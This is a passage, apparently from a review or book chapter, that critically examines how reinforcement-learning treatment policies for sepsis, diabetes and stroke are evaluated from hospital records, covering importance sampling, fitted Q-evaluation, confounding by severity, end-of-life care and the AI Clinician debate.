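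Komorowski and colleagues repeated the whole process 500 times with different clusterings and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence limit on its estimated value. Picking the best of 500 tends to favour a lucky one, so the test at other hospitals matters. The clinicians' policy had a median value of 56.9 in that test, and the AI policy had 84.5. The AI policy recommended less fluid than clinicians gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% in practice.

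### Scoring a policy on the patients who match it

Those values come from weighted importance sampling, a form of off-policy evaluation that concentrates on patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends. Patient *n* gets the weight

$$w_n = \prod_{t=1}^{T_n} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where π_e is the policy under evaluation, π_b is the behaviour policy, and *a*_t is the treatment the patient got at step *t* of a stay with *T*_n steps. The estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' rewards:

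$$\hat{V} = \frac{\sum_n w_n R_n}{\sum_n w_n}.$$

If the new policy allows only one treatment per state, each numerator is 1 when the doctor chose that treatment and 0 otherwise. A single disagreement makes the product zero, and the patient drops out of the calculation.

Suppose 1,000 patients each needed three decisions, and doctors chose the policy's treatment 20% of the time at each one. About 8 patients (1,000 × 0.2³) would match the policy at all three decisions, each with a weight of 125, and the outcomes of the other 992 would not affect the estimate. If survival scores 100 and death scores −100, and 7 of the 8 survive, the estimate is (700 − 100)/8 = 75. If only 6 survive, it falls to 50.

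An older version of the method divides by the total number of patients instead of the sum of the weights. It is correct on average but can produce impossible results. If 12 patients happen to match and 11 survive, it gives 125 × 1,000/1,000 = 125, although the maximum is 100. The weighted version gives 83 but has some bias.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), whose co-authors included three of the AI Clinician's developers, measured how many patients remain in practice. The group learned its own sepsis policies from MIMIC-III, also with 750 states, and tested each on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 patients had a weight above zero. Their stays lasted 3.7 four-hour blocks, or about 15 hours, compared with 13 blocks for all patients. Doctors have fewer chances to disagree with the policy during a short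 stay, but patients who leave intensive care that soon are not typical sepsis cases.

Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment in each state left only 167 of the 3,855 patients in the estimate. Gottesman and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report how many patients an estimate is based on, and to evaluate policies that allow several treatments in each state, because these exclude fewer patients.

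### Scoring a policy with a model

Fitted Q-evaluation, which Frost and colleagues used in their simulated diabetes trial, avoids discarding patients. Its model predicts *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward if a patient in state *s* gets treatment *a* and the new policy takes over afterwards. In their version, training minimises

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(r + \gamma^{\Delta t}\sum_{a'} \pi_e(a' \mid s')\,\hat{Q}(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big)^2\Big],$$

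where *r* is the recorded reward, Δ*t* is the time until the next decision, *s*′ is the patient's state then, and Q̂ is the model's own earlier estimate. The average covers every recorded decision, including those the new policy would not have made.

Suppose the woman with pneumonia is on 0.20 μg/kg/min of norepinephrine and her doctor leaves the dose alone. At the next step, the new policy would add vasopressin, which has a current estimated value of 60. With a discount of 0.99 and no reward yet, the target for the first decision is 0.99 × 60 = 59.4. If no doctor ever added vasopressin for a patient like her, the 60 is an extrapolation from other patients, and no outcome in the records can correct it.

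Predictions from a model can be far too optimistic. Gottesman and colleagues also estimated their policy's value using a model of how patients move between states, and got about 70. Given their discount and the average length of stay, a value of 50 would mean that no patients died.

### When no treatment looks best

Gottesman and colleagues also evaluated a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors. One of their weighted methods ranked it above every other policy, including the clinicians'. Only the healthier patients received treatment that matched this policy, which biased the estimate in its favour. The same bias appeared to favour low doses in Fang and colleagues' survival score.

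In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out a similar problem in the AI Clinician's own results, where giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 models. They argued that when patients die despite the best care, their deaths lower the clinicians' score but have almost no weight in the score of a policy that would have treated them differently.

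Jeter and colleagues then rebuilt the method with one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both fluid and vasopressors. Their program recommended no treatment for one patient whose mean arterial pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for hours. They blamed the evaluation, the original method's four-hour steps, and a reward based only on survival, not blood pressure.

The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the score of the no-drug policy reflects only the healthiest patients, but argued that the same bias could not explain the AI policy's score because that policy gives more vasopressors than clinicians do. They defended the survival reward by citing trials in which better short-term measurements, such as blood pressure or urine output, accompanied worse long-term survival. They also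 tested their table of transitions by simulating 2.5 million stays under the clinicians' policy. The simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data.

This only partly answers the criticism. The AI policy clearly differs from giving no drugs, but its score still depends mainly on patients whose doctors gave the treatments it recommends, and those patients may be unusual in other ways. The simulation shows that the table reproduces what happened under the clinicians' policy, but this is little evidence that the table is accurate for treatments they rarely gave.

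The developers had the better argument about the patient with low blood pressure. Jeter and colleagues had used a different model, and one case is weak evidence. The patient's own doctors had also accepted a pressure of 50 for more than 10 hours with little or no increase in the vasopressor dose. The developers thought external factors probably explained this. If so, the doctors had a reason that was not in the data, and a program that learns from outcomes cannot discover or account for that reason.

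As further evidence for the AI Clinician, Komorowski and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its advice and rose as the difference grew in either direction. Gottesman and colleagues found the same U-shaped curve for their own learned policy, but also for a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. For vasopressors, they could not tell the three curves apart. Any policy that mostly recommends low doses produces such a curve, because sicker patients get higher doses. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged another flaw in their analysis. It averaged the differences over each stay, so a patient who got a litre more fluid than advised and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

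Gottesman and colleagues also tested how much a learned policy depends on the way patients are grouped into states. They sorted patients into 100 groups and learned a policy, then repeated the process four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on just 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. A recommendation should at least stay the same when the same program is rerun on the same data before anyone reads it as a rule.

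### Comparisons the records cannot settle

Researchers often compare policies on ICU-Sepsis, a public simulation built from MIMIC-III in much the same way as the AI Clinician. It has 713 states and 25 treatments, or 17,825 combinations, but only 2,238 of these (13%) occurred more than 20 times in the records. The simulation uses assumed outcomes for the rest. By default, a treatment that is rare in a given state works as well as the average of the common treatments in that state. Under an alternative setting, it always leads to death.

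*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) calculates how much this choice matters. The simulation gives a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death, so a policy's value is the share of patients who survive.

| Policy | Rare treatments always kill | Rare treatments are average | Highest survival the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy limited to common treatments | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
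| A learned policy that sometimes uses rare ones | 70.5% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| Clinicians | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
| Treatments chosen at random | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

Choosing treatments at random is about as good as intensive-care medicine under the default setting, but nearly all patients die under the other setting. The records are not enough to determine which result is closer to the truth.

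Alif and colleagues propose accepting that one policy beats another only if its lowest possible value exceeds the other's highest. They calculate the lowest value by assuming that rare treatments kill. The highest value depends on whether rare treatments might be better than common ones. If rare treatments are never better, the best policy limited to common treatments beats the clinicians, 87.5% to 78.2%. If they might be better, the clinicians could reach 89.2%, so the comparison is inconclusive.

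The assumption that rare treatments have no hidden benefit is least convincing when applied to clinicians' decisions, because a doctor who gives an unusual treatment may have seen something that the 713 states do not capture. In the simulation, the clinicians' policy uses a rare treatment at least once in 47.6% of stays. Justified exceptions to usual practice would be among these rare treatments, so the simulation is least informative about the cases that matter most for finding unwritten rules.

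Few comparisons pass the strict test. Alif and colleagues ran 20 learning methods on 50 simulated datasets. Among pairs of policies in which at least one used rare treatments, 6.6% of comparisons could be settled from the data without the assumption and 46.3% with it. The second figure fell to 24.9% if rare treatments had a tenth of the greatest possible hidden benefit.

The test also depends on accurate information about the common treatments. In a separate sepsis simulator whose true workings the researchers knew, none of 152,237 accepted comparisons was wrong when that information was exact. When they estimated it from 2,000 to 10,000 simulated stays, as a real study would have to, 10.6% were wrong. In a similar test, leaving diabetes out of the patient states raised the error rate from 7.5% to 43.7%. Diabetes then acts as a hidden confounder, and no rule for handling rare treatments corrects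 for it.

### Four hazards defined by experts

A policy can also be checked for specific mistakes without estimating survival. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), who included some of the AI Clinician's original developers, checked that system this way in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They used expert opinion and the literature to define four hazardous decisions, then counted them at 984,269 points in MIMIC-III records. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, the pressure in a large vein near the heart, as a rough sign of how much fluid is in the circulation.

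| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 μg/kg/min | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
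| Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, over 10 litres of excess fluid, central venous pressure of 15 or more | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

The original AI Clinician made three of the four kinds of hazardous decision significantly less often than the clinicians. The difference was not significant for the fourth, withholding fluid from patients with low pressure in both places. Across all four, the clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions (2.2% of all points) and the AI Clinician made 20,079 (2.0%).

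Festor and colleagues then retrained the program with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, chosen by trial and error. The new policy made 18,929 hazardous decisions (1.9%), 12% fewer than the clinicians. It used low doses of vasopressors more often, probably to treat low blood pressure that the first version had left untreated.

The researchers conclude that the penalty barely affected performance, because the estimated value fell only from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians. These figures are hard to believe as forecasts. On the original system's scale, 99.5 means that almost every patient survives and 0 means that about half die, but 18.9% of patients in the AI Clinician's MIMIC-III data died within 90 days.

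The hazard counts are easier to interpret, but they depend on four hand-written rules being correct for every patient. Festor and colleagues found that doctors were more likely to break the rules by leaving very low blood pressure untreated when patients had little organ failure, low lactate and no sedation. The doctors may have tolerated a low reading because the patient was otherwise fairly well. If so, this is an unwritten exception, and the retraining penalised the program for following it. Some patients with brain injuries also need a high blood pressure, which the second rule does not allow for.

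A cluster of violations among similar patients in the list of hazards therefore also shows where to look for a missing exception.

### When to add vasopressin

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) narrowed the problem to one decision. Their program chose each hour whether to start vasopressin in patients already on norepinephrine. They trained it on the records of 3,608 patients at five University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hospitals and tested it on the records of another 628 UCSF patients and 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

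The reward combined survival in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, organ failure and norepinephrine dose, so the program received feedback every hour, unlike the AI Clinician. At the 227 other hospitals, the learned rule differed sharply from practice.

| At the start of vasopressin | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who get it | 31% | 87% |
| Norepinephrine dose (μg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
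| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| SOFA score (organ failure) | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The figures below the first row are medians. Even when clinicians gave vasopressin and the rule also recommended it, the starting hour matched for only 14% of patients.

Weighted importance sampling favoured the rule by 31 reward points (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). Among the 628 UCSF test patients, the difference was 15 points (−48 to 129). Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared mortality directly. They classified each patient's treatment in each hour as agreeing or disagreeing with the rule, and weighted patients to balance their recorded characteristics. Agreement was associated with lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91) and about half the odds of needing dialysis or similar kidney support (0.47), but with no difference in the odds of mechanical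 ventilation (1.00).

The researchers tested three simple triggers, such as starting vasopressin once norepinephrine exceeds 0.7, and each was associated with higher mortality than the clinicians' actual decisions. The learned rule depended mostly on the time since shock began, the SOFA score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate. If clinicians also combine several such factors, a single dose threshold would not describe their unwritten rule.

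### How well the result survives confounding

Patients who got vasopressin early may have differed in ways that the records do not show. The researchers tested for this in several ways, beginning with the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the whole result. It starts from a risk ratio *RR*:

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

Because death was common, the odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to an inverted risk ratio of roughly √(1/0.81) = 1.11, which gives an E-value of 1.46. A hidden factor associated with both agreement with the rule and mortality, at a modest risk ratio of 1.46 with each, could therefore account for the entire benefit. The records did not show where the infection was or how soon doctors brought it under control, and either could plausibly have associations that strong.

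Another check added characteristics of the hospitals and intensive-care units. The odds ratio for the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) hospitals, which supplied most of the test patients, was then 0.87, and its interval (0.75 to 1.01) just included 1, the value for no effect.

The researchers also checked for bias by testing for a link between following the rule and an outcome it cannot affect, whether a patient dies in an odd-numbered or an even-numbered hour. They found no significant link (1.17, from 0.94 to 1.44). Starting vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock, whatever the patient's condition, had no significant association with mortality either (1.10, from 0.94 to 1.30). If the rule does help patients, the benefit probably depends on choosing the right moment for each one.

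The result was more sensitive to design choices. With a discount of 0.99 per hour, a reward two days away keeps 62% of its value, and with 0.95 it keeps 9%. At 0.95, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and was no longer significant. The benefit also lost significance when the researchers used two-hour steps or weighted all parts of the reward equally. None of these alternatives is obviously wrong, so the 0.81 estimate looks less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

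Early vasopressin could help because patients in septic shock often lack the hormone, and giving it reduces their need for norepinephrine. An earlier randomised trial found signs of a benefit in less severe shock, although the difference between severity groups was not significant. But Kalimouttou and colleagues also suggest that the apparent benefit may arise because doctors who start vasopressin early watch their patients more closely in general. If so, a hospital that adopted the rule might see less benefit, since its patients would get the drug earlier but not the closer monitoring.

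### Local conventions and transfer between hospitals

The same study shows how much usual practice varies. Clinicians at UCSF added vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.14 μg/kg/min, while those at the UPMC hospitals added it at 0.6. If the woman with pneumonia were on 0.30, a program that accurately copied UCSF clinicians would probably have added vasopressin already, while one that accurately copied UPMC clinicians would probably wait.

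Differences between the patients may explain part of the gap. At the onset of shock, 57% of the UPMC patients were on a ventilator, compared with 19% of the UCSF patients from whom the program learned, and median lactate was 2.8 at UPMC and 1.9 at UCSF. To isolate the convention, researchers would have to compare patients at the two sites who had the same norepinephrine dose, lactate and organ failure. If the gap persisted, it would suggest a local habit or protocol, and doctors at each hospital could say which.

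A policy learned from outcomes can still reflect local conventions. In the UCSF data used to train the program, many patients started vasopressin at low norepinephrine doses and few at high ones, so there was little evidence about waiting. Applied to the UPMC patients, the program started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20, much closer to UCSF practice than to UPMC practice. It did not simply copy UCSF, where only about a quarter of patients got vasopressin, but UCSF practice may have limited the range of doses over which it could compare outcomes.

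The rule's advantage appeared in all three outside datasets, which is better evidence than a test at one hospital. But two of them cover only the time in intensive care, while the UPMC records also include other departments. If a patient's shock began in the emergency department, an intensive-care database may record its start too late, and the time since shock began is one of the rule's main inputs. A rule that works in intensive care could therefore give an emergency doctor the wrong advice, even if the biology is the same.

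The outside hospitals used to test a policy are also a selected group. In the AI Clinician's final test, the developers found more than 10,000 different free-text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions. They used deaths in hospital as the outcome because the database did not record deaths within 90 days. They also excluded hospitals whose data they doubted, including many that did not record the real-time rates of infusion pumps. The test therefore shows how the policy scored at hospitals with good records, but an agent might have to work at the excluded hospitals too.

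### Three tests in patients

Prospective trials could settle much of this, but they are rare. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies published from 2016 to early 2026. Of these, 45 relied only on past records, two used simulators, and three tested their programs in people. None of those three concerned sepsis or intensive care.

*Optimized Glycemic Control of Type 2 Diabetes with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a proof-of-concept trial of a program that was trained on records from two hospitals and divided each day into seven periods. *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (2023) tested programs that adjust the electrical stimulation of a patient's brain. A 2026 pilot study of a digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery mainly examined whether it was feasible.

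In all three conditions, patients and researchers can see fairly soon whether a treatment is working and can usually change it if it is not. But in sepsis, it may take weeks to find out whether a patient survived, and a bad dose can do irreversible harm within minutes. Success in these trials would therefore be limited evidence that a sepsis policy is safe.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) report in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* that the AI Clinician had entered prospective evaluation by 2023, and that its advice shifted the doses 86 intensive-care doctors chose for patients described on a screen. Researchers still use past records to estimate the value of new sepsis advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) uses both past records and experts' ratings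 of the possible treatments, which do not depend on finding patients who received them.

The vasopressin rule is a better candidate for a trial than a policy with 25 treatments, because doctors could follow it for one group of patients and use their own judgement for the other. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside. If 40% of patients die under usual care and the rule lowers this to 35%, a trial would need about 1,470 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two groups together would be far smaller than the 14,453 patients in the study, and random assignment would keep doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing a treatment from biasing the result.

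## How illness severity and end-of-life care produce false rules

Doctors tend to give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients, so a program may attribute deaths from the illness to the treatment. Researchers call this confounding by severity.

### A helpful drug that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with sepsis, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill. A drug lowers the risk of death from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 400 of the severely ill patients and 100 of the mildly ill.

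| | Severely ill | Mildly ill | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 160 of 400 die (40%) | 5 of 100 die (5%) | 165 of 500 die (33%) |
| No drug | 50 of 100 die (50%) | 40 of 400 die (10%) | 90 of 500 die (18%) |

A program that compares the totals would produce a rule against using the drug. Comparing patients of equal severity shows that the drug reduces deaths. If all 1,000 patients got it, 225 would die, compared with 300 if none did.

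This correction requires a good measure of severity. Suppose the researchers' score puts one patient in five in the wrong severity group. Among patients rated severely ill, 37.9% die with the drug and 30.0% without it. Among those rated mildly ill, 22.5% die with the drug and 12.4% without it. The drug looks harmful in both groups even after the researchers adjust for severity.

Albumin treatment for sepsis is a real example. Doutreligne and colleagues compared 3,559 patients in MIMIC-IV who got albumin with 14,862 who got salt solutions alone. The albumin patients had a higher average SOFA score (6.9 against 5.7), and 80.2% of them needed vasopressors, compared with 41.7% of the others. When the researchers adjusted only for social and demographic characteristics, or left out the biological measurements, the estimated effect of albumin was badly biased. When they adjusted for a full list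 of confounders, the estimate was close to the randomised trials' finding of no overall effect. Leaving out the other drugs patients received made little difference.

Doutreligne and colleagues could tell which adjustment was good enough only because trials had already provided the answer.

The bias can also favour a treatment. A patient who dies on the first day cannot start albumin on the second, so patients who start late have already survived for a while. This is called immortal time bias. When Doutreligne and colleagues allowed more time for treatment to begin, albumin looked markedly more effective.

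### How asthma came to look protective

Effective care can make a dangerous condition look harmless. In the mid-1990s, a US project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one program learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

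The pattern in the data was real. Doctors usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma directly to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than the general population's. The records contained a safety rule, that asthma calls for more care, but the program learned that asthma lowers risk. If an agent sent these patients home because of their low predicted risk, they would lose the care that had kept it low.

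A program that estimates the behaviour policy would have found the rule in the correct direction, because it is fitted to where doctors sent the patients, not to how many survived.

The project's most accurate models, neural networks, scored 0.86 on one dataset for ranking patients by risk, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The researchers still judged the networks too risky to use because, although they could have corrected the asthma error, they had no way to know what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also get aggressive care and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same false pattern about asthma but stored it as a single number that they could change.

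Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on the project's data for 14,199 patients. The model is mainly a set of graphs, one per characteristic, showing how that characteristic raises or lowers the predicted risk. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843), but asthma again lowered the predicted risk. An expert can delete or redraw the asthma graph.

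The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care, but said this needed investigation. The asthma rule was easy to correct because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Doctors could miss a false rule about something they know less well.

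### When doctors stop treatment on purpose

Some patients who are close to death, or their families, agree with the doctors to stop treatments that only prolong life. The doctors then withdraw vasopressors and give comfort care, which relieves symptoms such as pain. If this happened to the woman with pneumonia, her lactate might rise to 10 mmol/L while her norepinephrine fell to zero. Without a record of the decision, her doctors would seem to have stopped the drug because she was getting worse.

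Enough such cases can reverse the apparent relationship between lactate and dose. Suppose 100 patients have a lactate of 4. Doctors give 95 of them 0.30 μg/kg/min of norepinephrine, and the other 5 are on comfort care and get none. Another 100 patients have a lactate of 10. Doctors give 60 of them 0.40 μg/kg/min, and the other 40 are on comfort care and get none. The average dose falls from 0.285 to 0.24 as lactate rises, even though the dose for patients who are not on comfort care rises from 0.30 to 0.40.

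*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) argues that programs trained on sepsis records learn this false rule. It cites a review in which the share of intensive-care deaths that followed withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment ranged from 0% to 84%, so the size of the error could differ greatly between hospitals. It could also differ between groups of patients, since end-of-life decisions vary with ethnicity and income.

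### Three audits of two programs

Ren and Liao trained two programs, MedDT and HCT-RL, on MIMIC-III to recommend fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. MedDT learns to copy clinicians' doses. Its input includes the patient's earlier doses, so it can often predict the next dose by repeating the last one. HCT-RL combines copying with conservative Q-learning and gets no earlier doses as input.

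MedDT did better than HCT-RL on the usual measures. Its mean squared error in predicting clinicians' doses was lower (0.0098 against 0.0742), and its value estimated by fitted Q-evaluation was slightly higher (65.29 against 63.43).

The researchers then ran what they call a counterfactual clinical audit. They changed selected measurements in the test patients' records and checked whether the recommended doses changed as sepsis guidelines imply they should.

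| Change to the record | Expected response | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors in creatinine, a kidney test | Doses barely change | Average change 0.060 | Average change 0.032 |
| Lactate set to 15 levels, from low to very high | Treatment increases | Correlation −0.67 | Correlation +1.00 |
| Blood pressure lowered, alone or with rising heart rate and lactate | Vasopressor dose rises faster when all three worsen | About the same in both cases | Rises faster |

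The lactate audit replaces every lactate value in the patient's last 24 hours and leaves all other measurements unchanged. The correlation compares ranks, so it is +1 if treatment increases at every step and −1 if treatment decreases at every step. HCT-RL's treatment rose by about 10% from the lowest lactate level to the highest, while MedDT's fell by about 15% before partly recovering at extreme levels.

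Ren and Liao repeated the creatinine and blood pressure audits on MIMIC-IV without retraining the programs. MedDT now gave less vasopressor when all three measurements worsened than when only blood pressure fell. The program that matched clinicians' doses more closely had failed every audit. Whatever the cause, a close match did not guarantee a sensible response to a worsening patient.

### Did end-of-life care cause the failure?

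Ren and Liao explain MedDT's lactate response by pointing to patients on comfort care, but they did not isolate this cause. Their data did not label patients' goals of care. They also did not retrain MedDT without the patients from whom doctors had withdrawn treatment, which would have been the most direct test. If the lactate response turned upwards after this retraining, their explanation would be much stronger.

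Comparing MedDT with HCT-RL cannot replace this test, because the programs differ in several ways. For example, HCT-RL's training counts an error 21 times as heavily when the dose is above 0.01 as when it is near zero. This could teach it to keep doses up whether doctors had stopped the drug for comfort care or because the patient had recovered. HCT-RL also gives more weight to decisions that were rare for a patient's condition. The researchers intend this to reduce the influence of withdrawals, but their formula increases that influence where withdrawal is the rarer choice.

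Ren and Liao's data may not have included many of the clearest comfort-care cases. They prepared their records using the AI Clinician's method, and Ji and colleagues report that the public code for that method removes patients who were probably on comfort care. Ren and Liao do not report whether they kept this step.

The lactate audit also combines fluid and vasopressor doses into one number, the square root of the sum of their squares. On a common scale, changing from 3 units of fluid and 1 of vasopressor to 2 units of each lowers that number from 3.16 to 2.83, even though the vasopressor dose doubles. MedDT may therefore have learned to give less fluid to patients with high lactate, perhaps because they had already received a lot. The blood pressure audit measures vasopressors alone and does show a fault in MedDT, but it doesn't identify the cause either.

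### Does passing the audit show safety?

The rank correlation of +1.00 measures only direction. A program that increased treatment by 0.1% would get the same score as one that doubled it, and so would a program whose doses were all ten times too high. It is also unclear whether vasopressors should rise in the lactate audit, because the guidelines that Ren and Liao cite recommend adjusting vasopressors to meet blood pressure targets, and the audit leaves blood pressure unchanged.

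The same researchers designed HCT-RL and the audit it passed. They tested only two types of program, reported the lactate and blood pressure results for one training run of each, and did not run the lactate audit on MIMIC-IV. They describe the audit as a necessary screen that cannot show whether patients would do better, and call for trials before any use in hospitals.

An audit based on written guidelines could count a valid unwritten exception as a failure, as could the four hand-written hazard rules that researchers used to check the AI Clinician.

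### Prognosis hidden in the reward

Severity can also distort the reward that a program tries to maximise. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used a registry of 20 South Korean hospitals to study 44,894 patients who had had an ischaemic stroke, in which a clot cuts off blood to part of the brain. A program chose among six strategies, mostly combinations of clot-preventing drugs and cholesterol-lowering statins. The reward depended mainly on the patient's disability after three months, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

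Under fitted Q-evaluation, the learned policy scored 0.0069 higher than the doctors. When the reward also included a penalty for getting worse in the first 72 hours, the gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). That gain equals only about 0.06 points on the disability scale, but it looked reliable.

Rhee suspected that the reward mostly reflected how ill patients were on arrival. To remove this influence, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability from information recorded before treatment, and replaced the outcome part of the reward with

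$$r = -\frac{\text{actual disability} - \text{predicted disability}}{6}.$$

Suppose a patient with a severe stroke has a predicted score of 4 and recovers to 3, while a patient with a mild stroke has a predicted score of 1 and ends at 2. The original reward is higher for the second patient, even though the first did better than expected and the second did worse. The adjusted reward is +0.17 for the first and −0.17 for the second. After a similar adjustment to the penalty for early worsening, the learned policy's gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer significant (p = 0.291).

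To find out which adjustment mattered, Rhee used a factorial test, which tries every combination of the two.

| | Early worsening, original | Early worsening, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month outcome, original | +0.0101 | about +0.006 |
| Three-month outcome, adjusted | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

The value of 0.006 follows from the effects Rhee reports. Adjusting the three-month outcome lowered the gain by an average of 0.0101 (p = 0.001). Rhee states that this adjustment accounts for 218.6% of the total fall, because on its own it takes the gain from 0.0101 to below zero. That percentage depends on the order of the steps, and if the penalty is adjusted first, the outcome accounts for just under half of the fall.

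In theory, the adjustment should not have changed the gap in value between the doctors' policy and the learned policy. The predicted disability is fixed before treatment, so subtracting it changes the value of both policies by the same amount. The fall suggests that the original evaluation had not fully separated prognosis from treatment, possibly because the prediction used 743 features of each patient, while the policy used only 421.

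The adjusted reward also leaves out an extra penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery, which may explain part of the fall. An analysis of outcomes after one year avoids this problem because its original reward had neither term. In that analysis, the gain fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004 in 35,744 patients.

Full adjustment also nearly eliminated an apparent difference between hospitals. Before adjustment, the hospitals whose doctors agreed least with the program seemed to have the most to gain from it (a correlation of −0.495). Afterward, the correlation was −0.026. A program comparing local conventions could have wrongly treated the unadjusted correlation as evidence that some hospitals were following a bad rule.

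The adjustment may also remove some real benefit. Rhee estimates that it could remove up to 27% of a true effect, but even then the gain would be very small. There was also little room for improvement, because most patients already received the treatment that guidelines recommend. The result shows how an evaluation can mislead, but a program might still find real improvements where treatment varies more.

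### Why a high E-value did not reveal the problem

Before the adjustment, the gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which suggests that only an extremely strong hidden confounder could fully explain it. By comparison, the vasopressin study's E-value was 1.46.

The sepsis table at the start of this section shows how to read one. If nobody had recorded severity, the drug would appear to multiply the risk of death by 33/18 = 1.83, which gives an E-value of

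$$1.83 + \sqrt{1.83 \times 0.83} = 3.07.$$

Severe illness could easily explain this association. It is four times as common among treated patients (80% against 20%) and multiplies the risk of death by at least five, and both ratios exceed the E-value of 3. An E-value that size is weak evidence against confounding when doctors choose treatments by severity.

The E-value was the wrong check for the stroke study because it measures how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to explain away an estimate. Baseline severity was in the records and had entered the calculation through the reward. Researchers calculate the E-value from the estimate itself, so it cannot reveal a mistake in how they produced that estimate.

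Rhee's method of calculation also inflates the E-value of 18.37. The gain is not a risk ratio, so Rhee divided it by its standard error and took the exponential, a conversion the paper describes as non-standard. This turns a gain of 0.06 points in disability into a risk ratio of about 9.4. With this formula, halving the standard error would raise the E-value to nearly 180, even if the gain stayed the same.

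### Recording the goals of care

The most direct way to fix the end-of-life problem is to record the goal of treatment. Many hospitals already do this in part through code-status orders, which state the limits on a patient's treatment. *Reversals and limitations on high-intensity, life-sustaining treatments* describes Stanford's system, in which a senior doctor signs an order for Full Code, Partial Code, DNR (do not resuscitate) or Comfort Care.

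The Boston hospital that supplies MIMIC's data has a similar system. Its timed orders include one for "Comfort Measures Only", according to *Examining the Role of Race in End-of-Life Care*. *Code Status Transitions of Patients with Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* draws on dated code-status entries extracted from MIMIC-IV, and two researchers read the records to learn how each change came about. Researchers could therefore recover some of the labels missing from Ren and Liao's data.

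With a label for patients who have chosen comfort care, a program could learn a correct rule from the same decisions: withdraw vasopressors from those patients, and otherwise respond to a rising lactate as doctors do for patients they are trying to save.

A program that treated every do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order as a withdrawal of treatment would misread some patients' care. In a Saudi intensive care unit described in *Practice and Predictors of Do-Not-Resuscitate Orders in a Tertiary-Care Intensive Care Unit*, 55% of deaths occurred with a DNR order in place. But patients with these orders spent a median of five days on a ventilator, compared with one day for the others, so many were still getting intensive treatment. Orders may also come hours after the family and doctors have made the decision, and late charting can add to the delay.

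### Excluding or modelling comfort care

Researchers without labels can try to remove comfort-care patients. *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of 19,418 sepsis patients, excludes admissions in which doctors withdrew treatment. The AI Clinician's code, as Ji and colleagues describe it, excludes patients who received a vasopressor at some point, were off it when data collection ended, and died within 24 hours of that time.

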